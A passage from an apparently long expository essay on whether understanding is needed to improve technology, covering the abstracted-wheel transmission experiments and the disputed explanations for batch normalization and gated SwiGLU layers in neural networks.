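In a second set of 14 chains, students also wrote a theory for the next person, in fewer than 340 characters, beginning "The wheel covers the distance faster when…". These wheels improved at about the same rate as those in the first set, though they should have improved faster if explanations help people improve technology.

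Most of the theories were incomplete or wrong. Of the 56 students who inherited one, 15 received a theory about moment of inertia and 17 a theory about the centre of mass. Only six received a theory that covered both, and the other 18 received something irrelevant.

A partial theory changed which wheels people tried. Students who had read that weights should be close to the axle mostly built compact, balanced wheels, so they seldom saw what happened when the centre of mass moved. They scored higher than students without a theory on questions about inertia, but lower on questions about the centre of mass. Students who inherited a theory about the centre of mass pushed the top and right-hand weights far out, and they scored higher on the centre of mass but lower on inertia.

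This could have happened because the theory directed their attention to one kind of effect, or because it kept them from producing evidence of the other. To distinguish these explanations, Derex and colleagues looked at students who had inherited no theory. Those who built only balanced wheels also understood inertia better than centre of mass, and those who built only unbalanced ones showed the reverse pattern. This supports the second explanation, that narrow exploration was responsible. But these students chose their own wheels, so the comparison is not conclusive. Some may have built only balanced wheels because they already believed that balance mattered.

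The partial theories did not slow the chains down, apparently because there were only two quantities to learn about. Students' gains on one offset their losses on the other. A bow maker who focused on one dimension might overlook a dozen others, so inheriting a confident explanation could do more harm.

Theories may have helped understanding a little. In chains where students passed on their theories, test scores rose by an estimated 0.44 points more per position than in chains where they did not, with a plausible range of 0.03 to 0.81, which only just excludes zero. Students in the last position also did slightly better with an inherited theory than without one. Derex and colleagues do not regard this as substantial support for a benefit, but it is a reason not to treat the explanations as useless.

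### Disputes over the test

Soon after Derex and colleagues published their results, François Osiurak, a psychologist in Lyon, noticed that "no difference" was never the right answer on their test. In *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, an account of how his team came to repeat the experiment, he suggests that students may have expected each of the three answers to be correct about equally often. They would then have chosen "no difference" for about a third of the questions and got all of those wrong.

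The option also makes it harder to say what counts as guessing. A student who picks at random among the three answers will average 3.33, but one who rules out "no difference" and tosses a coin will average 5, which is more than the students scored. Their scores are above the guessing level only if they treated "no difference" as a possible answer. If all students made this mistake equally often, it would have lowered the scores in every position. That could have made a rise in understanding look smaller, but it would not by itself have hidden a large one.

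In *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture* (2021), Osiurak, Lasserre and colleagues used two new tests, each with 24 items that offered four possible answers and no "no difference" option. They also added a control group who had no experience of the wheel. This time, understanding rose along with speed. They attribute the improvement to "technical reasoning", the ability to think about the physical properties of objects, not necessarily in words, and apply what one learns to new situations.

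Their finding challenges the claim that understanding does not improve. It is weaker evidence that understanding makes the wheels faster, because later students start with better wheels and may learn from seeing them work. Osiurak and colleagues also found that people who had worked with the device understood it better than those who had not, even when nobody passed anything on to them. Understanding can therefore result from using and altering a device, as well as help improve it.

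If technical reasoning does not depend on words, that may also partly explain why the written theories helped so little. Someone could develop a good sense of where to put the weights but describe it badly in 340 characters, and the next student would receive the poor description without the skill.

In *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (2024), Högberg, Lombard and colleagues repeated the experiment in Gothenburg with 90 people in 18 chains of five. Everyone except the first person in each chain received a theory as well as two earlier configurations. Experimenters asked people in one group to explain their reasoning as they worked. People in another group passed on their two best configurations instead of their last two. Neither change made a clear difference, and wheel speed rose in all three groups.

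Högberg and colleagues measured understanding by giving people the pairs of wheels from the French experiment, without the "no difference" option, and by scoring each written theory from 0 to 4 for how much correct information it contained. Scores on the pairs had no relation to wheel speed. Theory scores rose by about 0.39 points per position over the first four positions, and people who wrote better theories also tended to build faster wheels. Theory scores fell in the fifth position, perhaps because those participants knew nobody would read what they wrote.

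Högberg and colleagues conclude from this that the original test was flawed. Participants had practised building wheels, but in the test they compared pictures of wheels that other people had designed. The test may have missed what they had learned, just as an interview could miss what a bow maker knows how to do.

Copying could also explain why the theories improved. Each person had read the previous person's theory, so a correct sentence could pass down the chain whether or not people understood it. A fairer test would ask people to write a theory without having inherited one, or to apply their theory to a new device. So far, some measure of understanding has risen with speed in two experiments but not in a third, and every measure has a weakness.

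### How much reasoning contributed

Whatever the students could explain, they tended to place the centre of mass either at the middle of the wheel or in the upper right, where it gives the best start. Derex and colleagues acknowledge that these intuitions sped up the improvement. A chain could try at most 25 of the 20,736 configurations, so it mattered a good deal which ones people considered. CNRS, the French research agency that helped to run the study, is therefore misleading when its *It is not necessary to understand a technology in order to improve it!* describes the configurations as "more or less random".

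Olivier Morin, who also disputed Henrich's account of manioc bread, makes this his main objection. He told Scientific American that an imperfect understanding of technology is still an understanding, and that "Learners do not tinker at random to produce pointless techniques". The students avoided changes that would have reduced both acceleration and speed. If reasoning supplies good variants, selective retention accounts for less of a technology's improvement.

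Boyd replied by citing a 2015 experiment he ran with Derex. Participants built virtual totem poles, which required making tools and using them to make other tools. The more complicated the task, the greater the advantage of people who could learn from others over those working alone. This result bears on the missing comparison with a lone inventor and supports the view that complex technology depends on social learning. It does not refute Morin's argument, because people who learn from each other can also reason about what they learn.

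Simpler technologies may leave more room for reasoning. In *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture*, Zwirner and Thornton (2015) studied people making baskets and argue that causal reasoning probably helped beginners plan their baskets and improve later attempts. Someone who finds a discarded basket can also examine it and work out how to make another. They accept that working this out is much less plausible when an artifact is causally opaque. A person who found a loaf of manioc bread could not tell that the dough had stood for two days to let cyanide escape.

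The same limit applies to a later experiment. In *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations*, Osiurak, Claidière and colleagues (2022) asked participants to improve a physical system using partial or degraded information. They argue that people do not need a perfect copy because they can reconstruct a good design by reasoning about it. Such reasoning would help preserve features whose benefits people can work out, but a feature whose benefit is hidden could be lost for good after a single careless copy, because reasoning would not restore it.

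Supporters of the cultural niche account also give reasoning a substantial role. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* describes how many people, each with fairly weak intelligence, can together produce more by inventing and choosing ideas than any genius could. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how much individuals need to understand, which probably varies from feature to feature, as it did among the Hadza.

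Researchers on the reasoning side have also used brain scans. *The technical-reasoning network is recruited when people observe others make or teach how to make tools* (2025) reports activity in brain areas associated with technical reasoning when people watch others make tools or teach toolmaking. This suggests that observers do more than memorise movements.

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes had already questioned what such evidence can establish. Her paper *The cognitive reality of causal understanding* points out that "technical reasoning" could mean ordinary reasoning about tools, or a special way of thinking that evolved along with them. Activity in a particular brain area does not decide between the two, because a general-purpose mental process can still rely on specialised areas. If the reasoning is ordinary, the experiments show only that people think when they deal with tools. Heyes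 still considers Osiurak's side well ahead in its use of cognitive science. Researchers who emphasise copying define it by its results and say little about the mental processes that produce it, so in her view they cannot yet answer his challenge.

She is also concerned that the participants in these experiments come from contemporary Western societies. Children in Vanuatu copy the steps of a procedure, including steps that serve no purpose, more faithfully than American children do, so people elsewhere may rely less on technical reasoning when they learn to use tools. Derex and colleagues also called for tests with non-Western participants. Högberg and colleagues add that people should be able to handle the device, as a bow maker handles a bow. Their own participants worked through a computer screen, and many did not at first notice the real wheel in front of them.

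## Batch normalization and its disputed explanation

In the wheel experiment, most of the theories that students inherited were incomplete or wrong. Engineers also inherited a theory with batch normalization, a component that makes neural networks train much faster. Its inventors proposed the theory when they published the method in 2015, and other researchers repeated it as fact. An experiment in 2018 cast serious doubt on the theory, but engineers kept using batch normalization.

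### What the method does to a batch

At any given point in a layer, each example in a training batch produces one number. Batch normalization adjusts these numbers in two steps:

*x̂* = (*x* − *μ*) / √(*σ*² + *ε*)

*y* = *γx̂* + *β*

Here *μ* is the mean of the batch, *σ* is its standard deviation, and *ε* is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training adjusts the scale *γ* and the shift *β* along with the network's other parameters.

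Suppose four examples produce the values 2, 4, 6 and 8. Their mean is 5, so subtracting it leaves −3, −1, 1 and 3. The squares of these average 5, so the standard deviation is √5, or about 2.24. Dividing by it gives −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If *γ* is 2 and *β* is 1, the layer passes on −1.68, 0.11, 1.89 and 3.68. If *γ* is √5 and *β* is 5, it passes on the original 2, 4, 6 and 8, so training can cancel the normalization wherever that lowers the loss.

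The values 20, 40, 60 and 80 would normalize to the same four numbers as 2, 4, 6 and 8, so multiplying a layer's weights by ten makes no difference to the layers after it. An example's result also depends on the rest of its batch. If the 8 had been a 12, the normalized value of the 6 would have been 0 instead of 0.45. A finished network may have to process one example at a time, so it uses averages collected during training instead of statistics from the current batch.

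### How much faster networks trained

In *Batch Normalization*, Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) tested the method on Inception, a network that sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. They counted the training steps each version of the network needed to reach 72.2% accuracy, the best the original achieved.

| Version | Steps to 72.2% | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original Inception | 31.0 million | 72.2% |
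| Batch normalization only | 13.3 million | 72.7% |
| With other changes and 5 times the step size | 2.1 million | 73.0% |
| With other changes and 30 times the step size | 2.7 million | 74.8% |

The claim of "14 times fewer training steps" in the paper's abstract comes from the third row. That version also trained without dropout, a common guard against overfitting, and shuffled its examples more thoroughly. The shuffling alone added about 1% to accuracy. Only the second row isolates batch normalization, and there it cut the number of steps by a little more than half.

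But the second row understates what the method made possible. When Ioffe and Szegedy gave the original network the fivefold step size, its parameters grew until the computer could no longer represent them. Sergey Ioffe later said in a talk that batch normalization cut training from a month to fifteen days, and that larger steps cut it to three, according to a viewer's account, *BatchNorm ten years on* (2025).

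### Internal covariate shift

Ioffe and Szegedy attributed the gains to reducing what they called internal covariate shift. Training changes all the layers at once, so later layers have to keep readjusting as the mean and spread of their inputs change. They argued that normalization makes each layer's inputs more stable by fixing their mean and spread, which makes the layer easier to train.

The drift could be especially harmful in networks that use the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−*x*), which is steep in the middle and flat at both ends. Its slope is 0.25 when *x* is 0 but only about 0.007 when *x* is 5. If drift pushes a layer's values towards the flat ends, changing the parameters barely affects the loss, so training almost stops. A sigmoid version of Inception never did better than chance without batch normalization, but reached 69.8% accuracy with it.

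To test the explanation, Ioffe and Szegedy trained a small network to read handwritten digits and plotted the inputs to one typical unit over time. With batch normalization, the inputs were steadier and the network was more accurate. The experiment showed that steadier inputs and higher accuracy occurred together, but not that one caused the other. Ioffe and Szegedy also suggested other ways the method might help, and wrote that its precise effect on gradients needed further study.

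*Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) uses internal covariate shift as an example of speculation that readers took for established explanation. Ioffe and Szegedy never specified how to measure this change in a layer's inputs, so nobody could say exactly what would prove them wrong. Another paper nevertheless called it "well-known" that the shift makes deep networks hard to train.

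### The "alchemy" dispute

In December 2017, Ali Rahimi of Google and Ben Recht received an award for an older paper at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. In his acceptance speech, Rahimi said that "Machine learning has become alchemy" (Synced, 2017), and he gave batch normalization as one example of a method that researchers used without understanding it. *Has artificial intelligence become alchemy?* (2018) summarises the wider charge that researchers did not know why some algorithms worked and had no rigorous way to choose between network designs.

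Yann LeCun, a neural-network pioneer then at Facebook, called the charge insulting and wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he argued that working devices, including the telescope, the steam engine and the aeroplane, have almost always come before the theory that explains them. He added that researchers had once abandoned neural networks for over ten years because they had no mathematical guarantee that training would succeed, even though the networks worked well in practice.

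The history of neural networks is LeCun's better argument, because it shows what a field can lose by refusing to use methods it cannot explain. His list of inventions supports the weaker conclusion that a device can work before anyone understands it. All his examples succeeded, so to judge how far engineers should trust an unexplained method, one would also need to count the methods that people believed in and later found useless. Mokyr's account of European technology before 1750 gives another reason for caution, because inventions that nobody understood tended to stop improving.

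LeCun was also arguing against a stronger demand than Rahimi and Recht say they intended. In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), they explain that they wanted better experiments more than they wanted more theorems, and were not asking anyone to invent less. They also say that they meant "alchemy" to describe a method that gets practical results, and that Rahimi accidentally left out a sentence saying that batch normalization "works amazingly well in practice". Given these clarifications, the two sides mainly disagree about how much effort should go into explanation, and neither offered evidence on that.

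The addendum also corrects an example from the talk. To illustrate how fragile gradient descent is, Rahimi and Recht had described a training failure that followed a change in rounding. A colleague found that the new rounding had turned a setting of 0.999 into 1, which made the program divide by zero. The correction weakens their example but supports their view that simple checks can clear up apparent mysteries.

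Their most useful point for understanding opaque features is that engineers adjust a network's design until the usual training method works on it, so the designs that survive are the ones that suit that method. As a result, a training method that reduces error faster can produce a network that does worse on new examples. By the same argument, a component may be valuable partly because engineers have tuned everything else around it, and an ablation in such a network would overstate how much the component would help elsewhere.

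*Looking for car keys under the streetlight*, a blog post about the dispute, agrees with LeCun that engineers should not limit themselves to methods they can explain. It also defends theorists who study unrealistically simple cases, because such cases are a sensible place to start if the aim is understanding.

### Adding noise on purpose

*How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2018) reported the kind of experiment Rahimi and Recht had called for. If batch normalization works by keeping each layer's inputs steady, making them unsteady again should remove the benefit. The researchers therefore added random noise to the values immediately after normalizing them, and changed the noise's mean and spread at every training step.

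One experiment compared three versions of an image-recognition network: one without batch normalization, one with it, and one with batch normalization plus noise. The inputs to the noisy version's layers were less steady than those in the network without batch normalization. Yet the noisy version trained almost as well as the ordinary batch-normalized network and much better than the one without. The same amount of noise stopped the unnormalized network from training at all.

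These results are strong evidence that batch normalization can help even when the mean and spread of a layer's inputs are unsteady. They don't show that drift is harmless, because each layer in the noisy network normalized its values again before receiving more noise, so the disturbances could not build up from layer to layer as they could in the unnormalized network. Batch normalization might still help by stopping drift from accumulating, although that differs from the original claim.

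Santurkar and colleagues also tried a definition of internal covariate shift based on what a layer has to do in response to the others. They calculated the gradient for a layer's parameters, updated all the earlier layers, and calculated it again:

shift = ‖*G*(before) − *G*(after)‖

A large difference between the gradients before and after the earlier layers are updated means that those updates have changed which way this layer's weights should move. Batch normalization often made the difference larger. The clearest case was a simplified 25-layer network with no nonlinear functions between layers, which showed almost no shift throughout training without batch normalization. Adding batch normalization made the two gradients almost unrelated, yet the network trained far better.

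### A smoother loss surface

Santurkar and colleagues instead proposed an explanation based on the loss surface, which is the loss plotted against the network's parameters. Gradient descent computes the slope at one point and then takes a step. If the slope changes sharply over the length of that step, the step may go too far and increase the loss.

A network with one parameter *θ* and the loss *L* = ½*kθ*² shows why smoothness matters. The slope is *kθ*, so *k* determines how quickly it changes from place to place. A step of size *η* gives

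*θ*(new) = (1 − *ηk*) *θ*(old)

This moves *θ* closer to the minimum at zero only if *η* is less than 2/*k*. The step size must be below 0.2 when *k* is 10, but only below 1 when *k* is 2. A smoother surface therefore allows larger steps, which had given Ioffe and Szegedy most of their speedup.

Santurkar and colleagues measured smoothness in real networks by moving various distances along the gradient and recording how the loss and the gradient changed. Early in training, the gradient changed nearly a hundred times as much without batch normalization as with it.

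They also proved a limit on how steep the loss can be with respect to a layer's outputs. In simplified form, it is

(steepness with normalization)² ≤ (*γ*²/*σ*²) × [(steepness without)² − *A* − *B*]

*A* is the part of the gradient that would shift all the outputs in a batch together, and *B* is related to the part that would stretch them. Normalization cancels both kinds of change, so they no longer affect the loss. The factor in front also helps when *σ* is larger than *γ*. But the proof covers one added layer and treats *γ* and *β* as fixed, so it does not describe all of training.

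Santurkar and colleagues also tested alternatives to batch normalization that replaced the standard deviation with other measures of size, such as the average absolute value. These alternatives made the inputs' distribution shift more than in an unnormalized network, but they smoothed the loss surface and sped up training about as well as batch normalization did. The researchers concluded that the success of batch normalization might be "somewhat serendipitous". On this view, Ioffe and Szegedy were trying to reduce the shift in the inputs' distribution and happened to smooth the loss surface.

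The evidence for smoothness is stronger than the original evidence for covariate shift, since it includes direct measurements, a mathematical argument and several alternative methods. However, the experiments changed smoothness only by adding or removing some form of normalization, which also has other effects. They show that smoothness and fast training occur together, but not how much of the speed comes from smoothness.

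One of Santurkar and colleagues' mathematical claims, that batch normalization puts a network's starting parameters closer to a good solution, has also turned out to be false. Dannemann and Junike (2025) disproved it in *Batch normalization does not improve initialization*, using a network with one unit and three training examples. If the unnormalized network starts at its optimal parameters, the claim implies that those parameters are also optimal after normalization, but the gradient there is not zero, so they are not. The paper's title overstates this result, because one counterexample shows only that batch normalization does not always improve the starting point. The result also doesn't affect the measurements of smoothness.

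### Other explanations, and which can be true together

Ioffe and Szegedy had themselves suggested that batch normalization controls the size of updates. Since it cancels the overall scale of a layer's weights, doubling the weights leaves the output unchanged but halves their gradient. Weights that have grown large therefore change more slowly, which limits further growth and makes large step sizes safer. This could partly explain why the loss surface is smoother, so the two explanations are compatible.

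They also suggested that random batches prevent a network from memorising its examples. The same photograph produces slightly different values each time it appears, because the other photographs in its batch change. This would help explain why accuracy improves on new photographs, while smoothness mainly explains why training is faster. Both explanations can be true, and the benefit of thorough shuffling supports the one about random batches.

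Other researchers have studied different effects. Santurkar and colleagues cite work by Balduzzi and others, who found that gradients in deep networks without batch normalization become nearly unrelated to each other. Morcos and others found that batch-normalized networks rely less on any single direction in their internal values. A forum post by Joanne, in *A Theory in Flux Yet Still Legendary*, summarises a 2022 geometric account in which batch normalization adapts the network to its data at the start, and random batches then widen the margins between categories. *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* (2025) groups the theories by whether normalization makes training easier, widens the range of functions a network can represent, or limits how complex those functions become.

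Most of these explanations are compatible because they concern different effects or describe the same effect at different levels. The main exception is the original account, which attributes the benefit to steady inputs. That account cannot be right in its simple form if the noise experiment holds for networks in general.

Nobody seriously disputes that batch normalization speeds up training and allows larger steps. *Impact of Batch Normalization on Convolutional Network Representations* (2025) says the dominant view is that it makes optimization easier. How much each mechanism contributes is still unknown, and Dannemann and Junike write that how the method works is "not yet fully understood". Engineers have therefore had the second grade of knowledge about batch normalization since 2015, but only part of the third.

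The old explanation is also still taught. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) introduces batch normalization by describing how the inputs to each layer drift. It then presents easier optimization as the useful intuition, so students learn both explanations together.

### Networks without batch normalization

Batch normalization has practical drawbacks, whatever the reason for its success. It needs a reasonably large batch, and the network has to behave differently in training than in use. Researchers have also reported that batch-normalized image classifiers can be easier to fool with tiny, deliberately chosen changes to a picture, a weakness that an ablation scored on ordinary photographs would not reveal.

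Some engineers kept normalization but stopped using the batch. Transformers, the networks behind modern language models, mostly use layer normalization, which calculates the mean and standard deviation from the numbers that represent a single word or word fragment. RMSNorm, now common in language models, divides each number by the square root of the average square, without subtracting the mean. It would turn 2, 4, 6 and 8 into about 0.37, 0.73, 1.10 and 1.46. Its success suggests that subtracting the mean, half of the original procedure, is not essential in these networks.

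Others tried to remove normalization altogether. Santurkar and colleagues mention two functions, ELU and SELU, that improve networks comparably to batch normalization. By 2021, researchers had trained competitive image networks without normalization by controlling the scale of the weights and limiting large gradients.

LeCun returned to the subject as a co-author of a study of normalization in transformers. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, plotted the values going into layer normalization against those coming out. In the deeper layers the plots formed an S-shaped curve. About 99% of the points lay on the nearly straight middle section, while the few extreme values ended up much closer to the rest. The researchers suspected that this squashing was what made normalization important, so they replaced the layers with a function that has the same shape:

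DyT(*x*) = *γ* tanh(*αx*) + *β*

The function tanh rises steeply near zero and levels off at −1 and 1. Training adjusts the parameter *α*, which determines where the curve begins to level off. The calculation uses no mean or standard deviation and treats each number separately.

A large image classifier scored 83.6% with the new function and 83.1% with layer normalization. Four language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters got the same average scores on 15 tasks as their RMSNorm counterparts, and their training losses differed by at most 0.01. The largest of three image generators did slightly worse with the new function. The language models also needed one extra parameter and a different starting value for *α*.

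These results are good evidence that transformers can train well without calculating a mean or standard deviation. They are weaker evidence about batch normalization in the image networks Ioffe and Szegedy designed it for. IEEE's *Batch normalization* describes it as still standard in those networks.

In July 2025 Ioffe and Szegedy received the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) Test of Time award for their 2015 paper. SlidesLive's *Batch Normalization* (2025) lists the award talk under the subtitle "the right, the wrong, and the unexpected". About halfway through the talk, Ioffe discussed later research for and against the proposed reasons for the method's success. The method has spread throughout the field, but the award does not settle which explanation is correct.

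### Whether the explanations changed practice

The disputed explanation changed practice most, because it led to the invention of batch normalization. Ioffe and Szegedy designed the method to reduce internal covariate shift, so they did not find it by accident, even if it works for a different reason. The kayak rudder, which Jens Reimer copied from ships, has a similar history. In both cases, a plausible idea suggested something worth trying, and other people kept it because it worked.

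The same explanation also shaped at least one successor. *Normalization Propagation* (2016) describes a method designed to reduce internal covariate shift without relying on batches. Avoiding batches has practical benefits, such as allowing training on one example at a time, so the method could be useful even if the theory behind it is wrong.

Components that engineers adopted because of the smoothness explanation are harder to find. Santurkar and colleagues hoped the explanation would encourage a systematic search for better forms of normalization. But layer normalization already existed when they published, and Zhu and colleagues attribute that method's popularity to its simplicity and wide applicability.

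The observation about squashing had a more direct effect, because it led Zhu and colleagues to their replacement for normalization. The theory again came afterward. *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions* (2025) worked out how such functions relate to layer normalization and derived one that handles extreme values more like normalization does.

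*Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) examines which properties of a function affect training, then reports a large search for the function that performs best. The search found Derf, an S-shaped curve that outperformed both layer normalization and tanh on images, speech and DNA. The paper's analysis suggests that Derf improves performance on new examples, not just the fit to the training data.

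## Gated layers in language models

The gated feed-forward layer, a part of most modern language models, at first had no theory of why it worked, unlike batch normalization, which Ioffe and Szegedy published with one. In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, Shazeer (2020) found that several kinds of gated layer improved a language model, but offered no explanation. One of them, SwiGLU, has since become standard in open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Researchers have now proposed explanations, but the evidence comes mostly from small or simplified networks.

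### One unit with a gate

A transformer alternates between two kinds of layer. Attention layers combine information from different positions in a text, and feed-forward layers then process each position separately. The original feed-forward layer is

FFN(*x*) = *W*₂ max(0, *W*₁*x*)

Here *x* is the list of numbers that represents one word or word fragment. Multiplying it by the table *W*₁ gives a longer list, whose entries engineers call hidden units. The function max(0, ·), known as ReLU, replaces negative entries with zero, and *W*₂ turns the result into a list of the original length.

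A gated layer calculates two lists from *x* and multiplies them entry by entry, which the symbol ⊙ represents:

SwiGLU(*x*) = *W*₂ [Swish(*Wx*) ⊙ *Vx*]

*Wx* contains the gate inputs and *Vx* the values. Swish multiplies a number by its own sigmoid, so Swish(*z*) = *z*/(1 + e^−*z*).

Suppose a unit has a gate input of 2 and a value of 3. The sigmoid of 2 is about 0.88, so Swish gives 1.76 and the unit's output is 1.76 × 3, or 5.28. If the gate input is −2 instead, the sigmoid is about 0.12, Swish gives −0.24, and the output is −0.72. With a gate input of −10, the output is about −0.001, so the unit is practically off.

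The gated layer has three tables of parameters where the original has two, so at the same width it would have 50% more parameters. It might then do better merely because it was bigger, so Shazeer cut its hidden units by a third. His ungated layers had 768 inputs and 3,072 hidden units, which makes 2 × 768 × 3,072, or about 4.7 million parameters. The gated ones had 2,048 hidden units, and 3 × 768 × 2,048 is exactly the same number.

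### Shazeer's comparison

Shazeer trained otherwise identical transformers to fill in missing stretches of web text. He measured their log-perplexity, the average of the −ln *p* loss described earlier, on text they had not seen. He then trained each model further on language-understanding tasks and scored it on benchmarks including GLUE and SuperGLUE. GELU, one of the ungated alternatives, is a smooth function similar to ReLU. The gated layers differ from each other only in the function they apply to the gate input, and the bilinear layer applies none.

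| Layer | Loss, short runs (spread) | Loss, full run | GLUE | SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, no gate | 1.997 (0.005) | 1.677 | 83.80 | 72.76 |
| GELU, no gate | 1.983 (0.005) | 1.679 | 83.86 | 72.98 |
| Swish, no gate | 1.994 (0.003) | 1.683 | 83.60 | 72.40 |
| GLU (sigmoid gate) | 1.982 (0.006) | 1.663 | 84.20 | 73.95 |
| Bilinear | 1.960 (0.005) | 1.648 | 83.79 | 73.81 |
| ReGLU (ReLU gate) | 1.953 (0.003) | 1.645 | 84.67 | 73.66 |
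| GEGLU (GELU gate) | 1.942 (0.004) | 1.633 | 84.12 | 73.96 |
| SwiGLU (Swish gate) | 1.944 (0.010) | 1.636 | 84.36 | 74.56 |

After the full run, every gated layer had a lower loss than every ungated one. SwiGLU's loss was 0.041 lower than ReLU's, so the model typically gave the correct fragment a probability of about 19.5% instead of 18.7%. This modest gain required no extra parameters or computation.

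The differences between gated layers are much smaller. GEGLU beat SwiGLU by 0.003 in the full run and by 0.002 in the short runs, where SwiGLU's own results varied by more than that. Shazeer repeated the short runs, which were an eighth as long, four times for each layer, but trained each full model only once. Short runs can also give a misleading ranking, since ReLU was the worst ungated layer in the short runs and the best in the full one.

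The benchmark scores are even less reliable, because each comes from a single round of further training. Shazeer quotes standard deviations that an earlier study measured on the ReLU model, 0.24 points for GLUE and 0.42 for SuperGLUE. SwiGLU led ReLU by 0.56 points on GLUE and a more convincing 1.80 on SuperGLUE. On SQuAD, a test of answering questions about a passage, it led by only 0.16 points, which is within the usual variation. The bilinear layer had a clearly lower loss than ReLU but the same GLUE score, so a lower loss did not always mean better performance on tasks.

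The results support using a gate much more strongly than they support any particular gate. Shazeer ended the paper by attributing the layers' success, "as all else, to divine benevolence". This unusually open admission that he had only the second grade of knowledge came about two years after the "alchemy" dispute.

### How SwiGLU spread

Google's PaLM, a large language model from 2022, used SwiGLU, and Meta's first LLaMA models used it a year later. In *LLaMA*, Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) list three changes to the original transformer and the model that inspired each one: PaLM for SwiGLU, GPT-3 for the placement of normalization, and GPT-Neo for the way the network represents word order. They cite Shazeer for the claim that SwiGLU improves performance, but their description of the architecture includes no ablation of their own.

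They did not copy PaLM exactly, however. PaLM had kept the full hidden width, while Touvron and colleagues went back to Shazeer's two-thirds.

Copying features from successful models is like copying the arrowheads of successful hunters, because the copier may not know which features caused the success. PaLM used SwiGLU, but many of its other features could have accounted for its performance, so its success was weak evidence for SwiGLU in particular. Shazeer's controlled comparison makes it unlikely that gating spread only because successful models happened to use it. The choice of Swish over GELU could well have spread that way, because his results gave no reason to prefer Swish.

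The team behind BLOOM, an open multilingual model, did run its own test of SwiGLU against GELU. Le Scao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?*, trained models with 1.3 billion parameters and averaged their accuracy over 27 tasks. SwiGLU scored 42.95% and GELU 42.79%, where guessing would give 33.3%. The difference is tiny, and the paper reports no repeated runs. By comparison, changing how the network represented word order changed the score by two points.

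One team adopted SwiGLU on the strength of earlier work. The BLOOM team measured a slight benefit from it but used GELU because SwiGLU had seemed slower to train. They later traced most of the slowdown to the reduced width of 5,456 units, which graphics chips could not divide evenly among their processors. This problem was unrelated to gating, and the team recommended SwiGLU for future models.

Some later models use the GELU gate, including Google's Gemma and a revised version of the model Shazeer used in his tests, according to *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026). But *Prox* (2026) describes SwiGLU as still the most widely adopted gated layer and gives Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral as examples. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) adds OLMo. SwiGLU has also become the standard point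 of comparison for other designs. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* (2026), which re-tests changes to the transformer, uses it as the baseline and treats GEGLU as a modification.

### Parabolas instead of straight lines

Queiruga (2026), in *Divine Benevolence is an x²*, a paper for the ICLR machine-learning conference, takes its title from Shazeer's remark and proposes a mathematical answer. Consider a layer with one input number *x* and a ReLU gate. While the gate is open, a unit adds

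*D*(*Gx* + *g*)(*Ux* + *u*) = *DGUx*² + *D*(*Gu* + *gU*)*x* + *Dgu*

to the output, where all the letters except *x* are parameters. An ungated unit adds only *D*(*Gx* + *g*), a straight line. The ungated layer therefore approximates a curve with straight segments, and the gated layer with pieces of parabolas.

Queiruga shows how to choose the parameters. Divide the range of *x* into *n* equal intervals of width *h* = 1/*n*, and let one more unit switch on at each boundary. In the ungated layer, set each new unit's weight so that the output meets the target curve at the next boundary. Between boundaries the straight segment misses the target's curvature, which leaves an error proportional to *h*². A gated unit has additional parameters that can match the curvature too, so the remaining error is proportional to *h*³. Since the number of parameters *P* grows in proportion to *n*,

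error without gate ∝ *P*^−2

error with gate ∝ *P*^−3

Doubling the parameters divides the first error by four and the second by eight.

The derivation shows that good parameters exist when the target is a smooth function of one variable and the data are unlimited and noiseless, but it doesn't show that training will find them. To test whether it does, Queiruga fitted networks of 1 to 50 units to a single smooth curve and measured exponents of −2.18 without the gate and −3.12 with it. The training conditions were unusually favourable, because the starting boundaries were evenly spaced and the optimization method was much more precise than those used for language models.

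The pattern became less regular with more inputs. The exponents were −0.91 and −1.55 for a function of two variables, −0.25 and −0.39 for measurements of aircraft wing noise with five inputs, and both −0.09 for Californian house prices with eight inputs. All of these tests involved reconstructing or predicting numerical values, not text.

Queiruga expects the exponent to be divided by the number of inputs. In the smallest LLaMA model, each feed-forward layer has 4,096 inputs, and dividing an exponent of 2 or 3 by 4,096 would leave almost no improvement with size. Language models do improve with size, so the simple rule cannot apply to them directly. Queiruga also cautions that the effect may not dominate in large models, and that the functions their layers compute may not be smooth enough to benefit.

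Shazeer's bilinear layer had a lower loss than any ungated layer he tested, which also suggests that the account is incomplete. If several bilinear units share a single input, their outputs add up to one parabola, however many units there are, so a wider layer could not follow a curve more closely. Multiplication probably helps in some other way as well, perhaps by combining different inputs, a possibility Queiruga mentions.

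Queiruga has at least used the theory to design something new, a "Gated Quadratic Unit" that multiplies in a third list. Queiruga hoped for an exponent of −4 and measured about −3.5 on the one-variable curve.

### Faster training

A rival account attributes the benefit to the speed of training. Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers*, studied how much training on one example disturbs a network's output on another. They measured this with a table *K*, in which the entry for examples *i* and *j* is large if both call for similar changes to the parameters. For a very wide two-layer network with ReLU, they derived the approximation

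*K*(*i*,*j*) with gate ≈ *K*(*i*,*j*) without gate × (*x*(*i*) · *x*(*j*))/*d*

where *d* is the number of inputs and the dot product measures how similar the two examples are. If the changes that two examples call for have a similarity of 0.8, on a scale where 1 means identical in direction, and the examples themselves have a similarity of 0.5, the gate reduces the first figure to 0.4. The network can then correct one example with less effect on the other.

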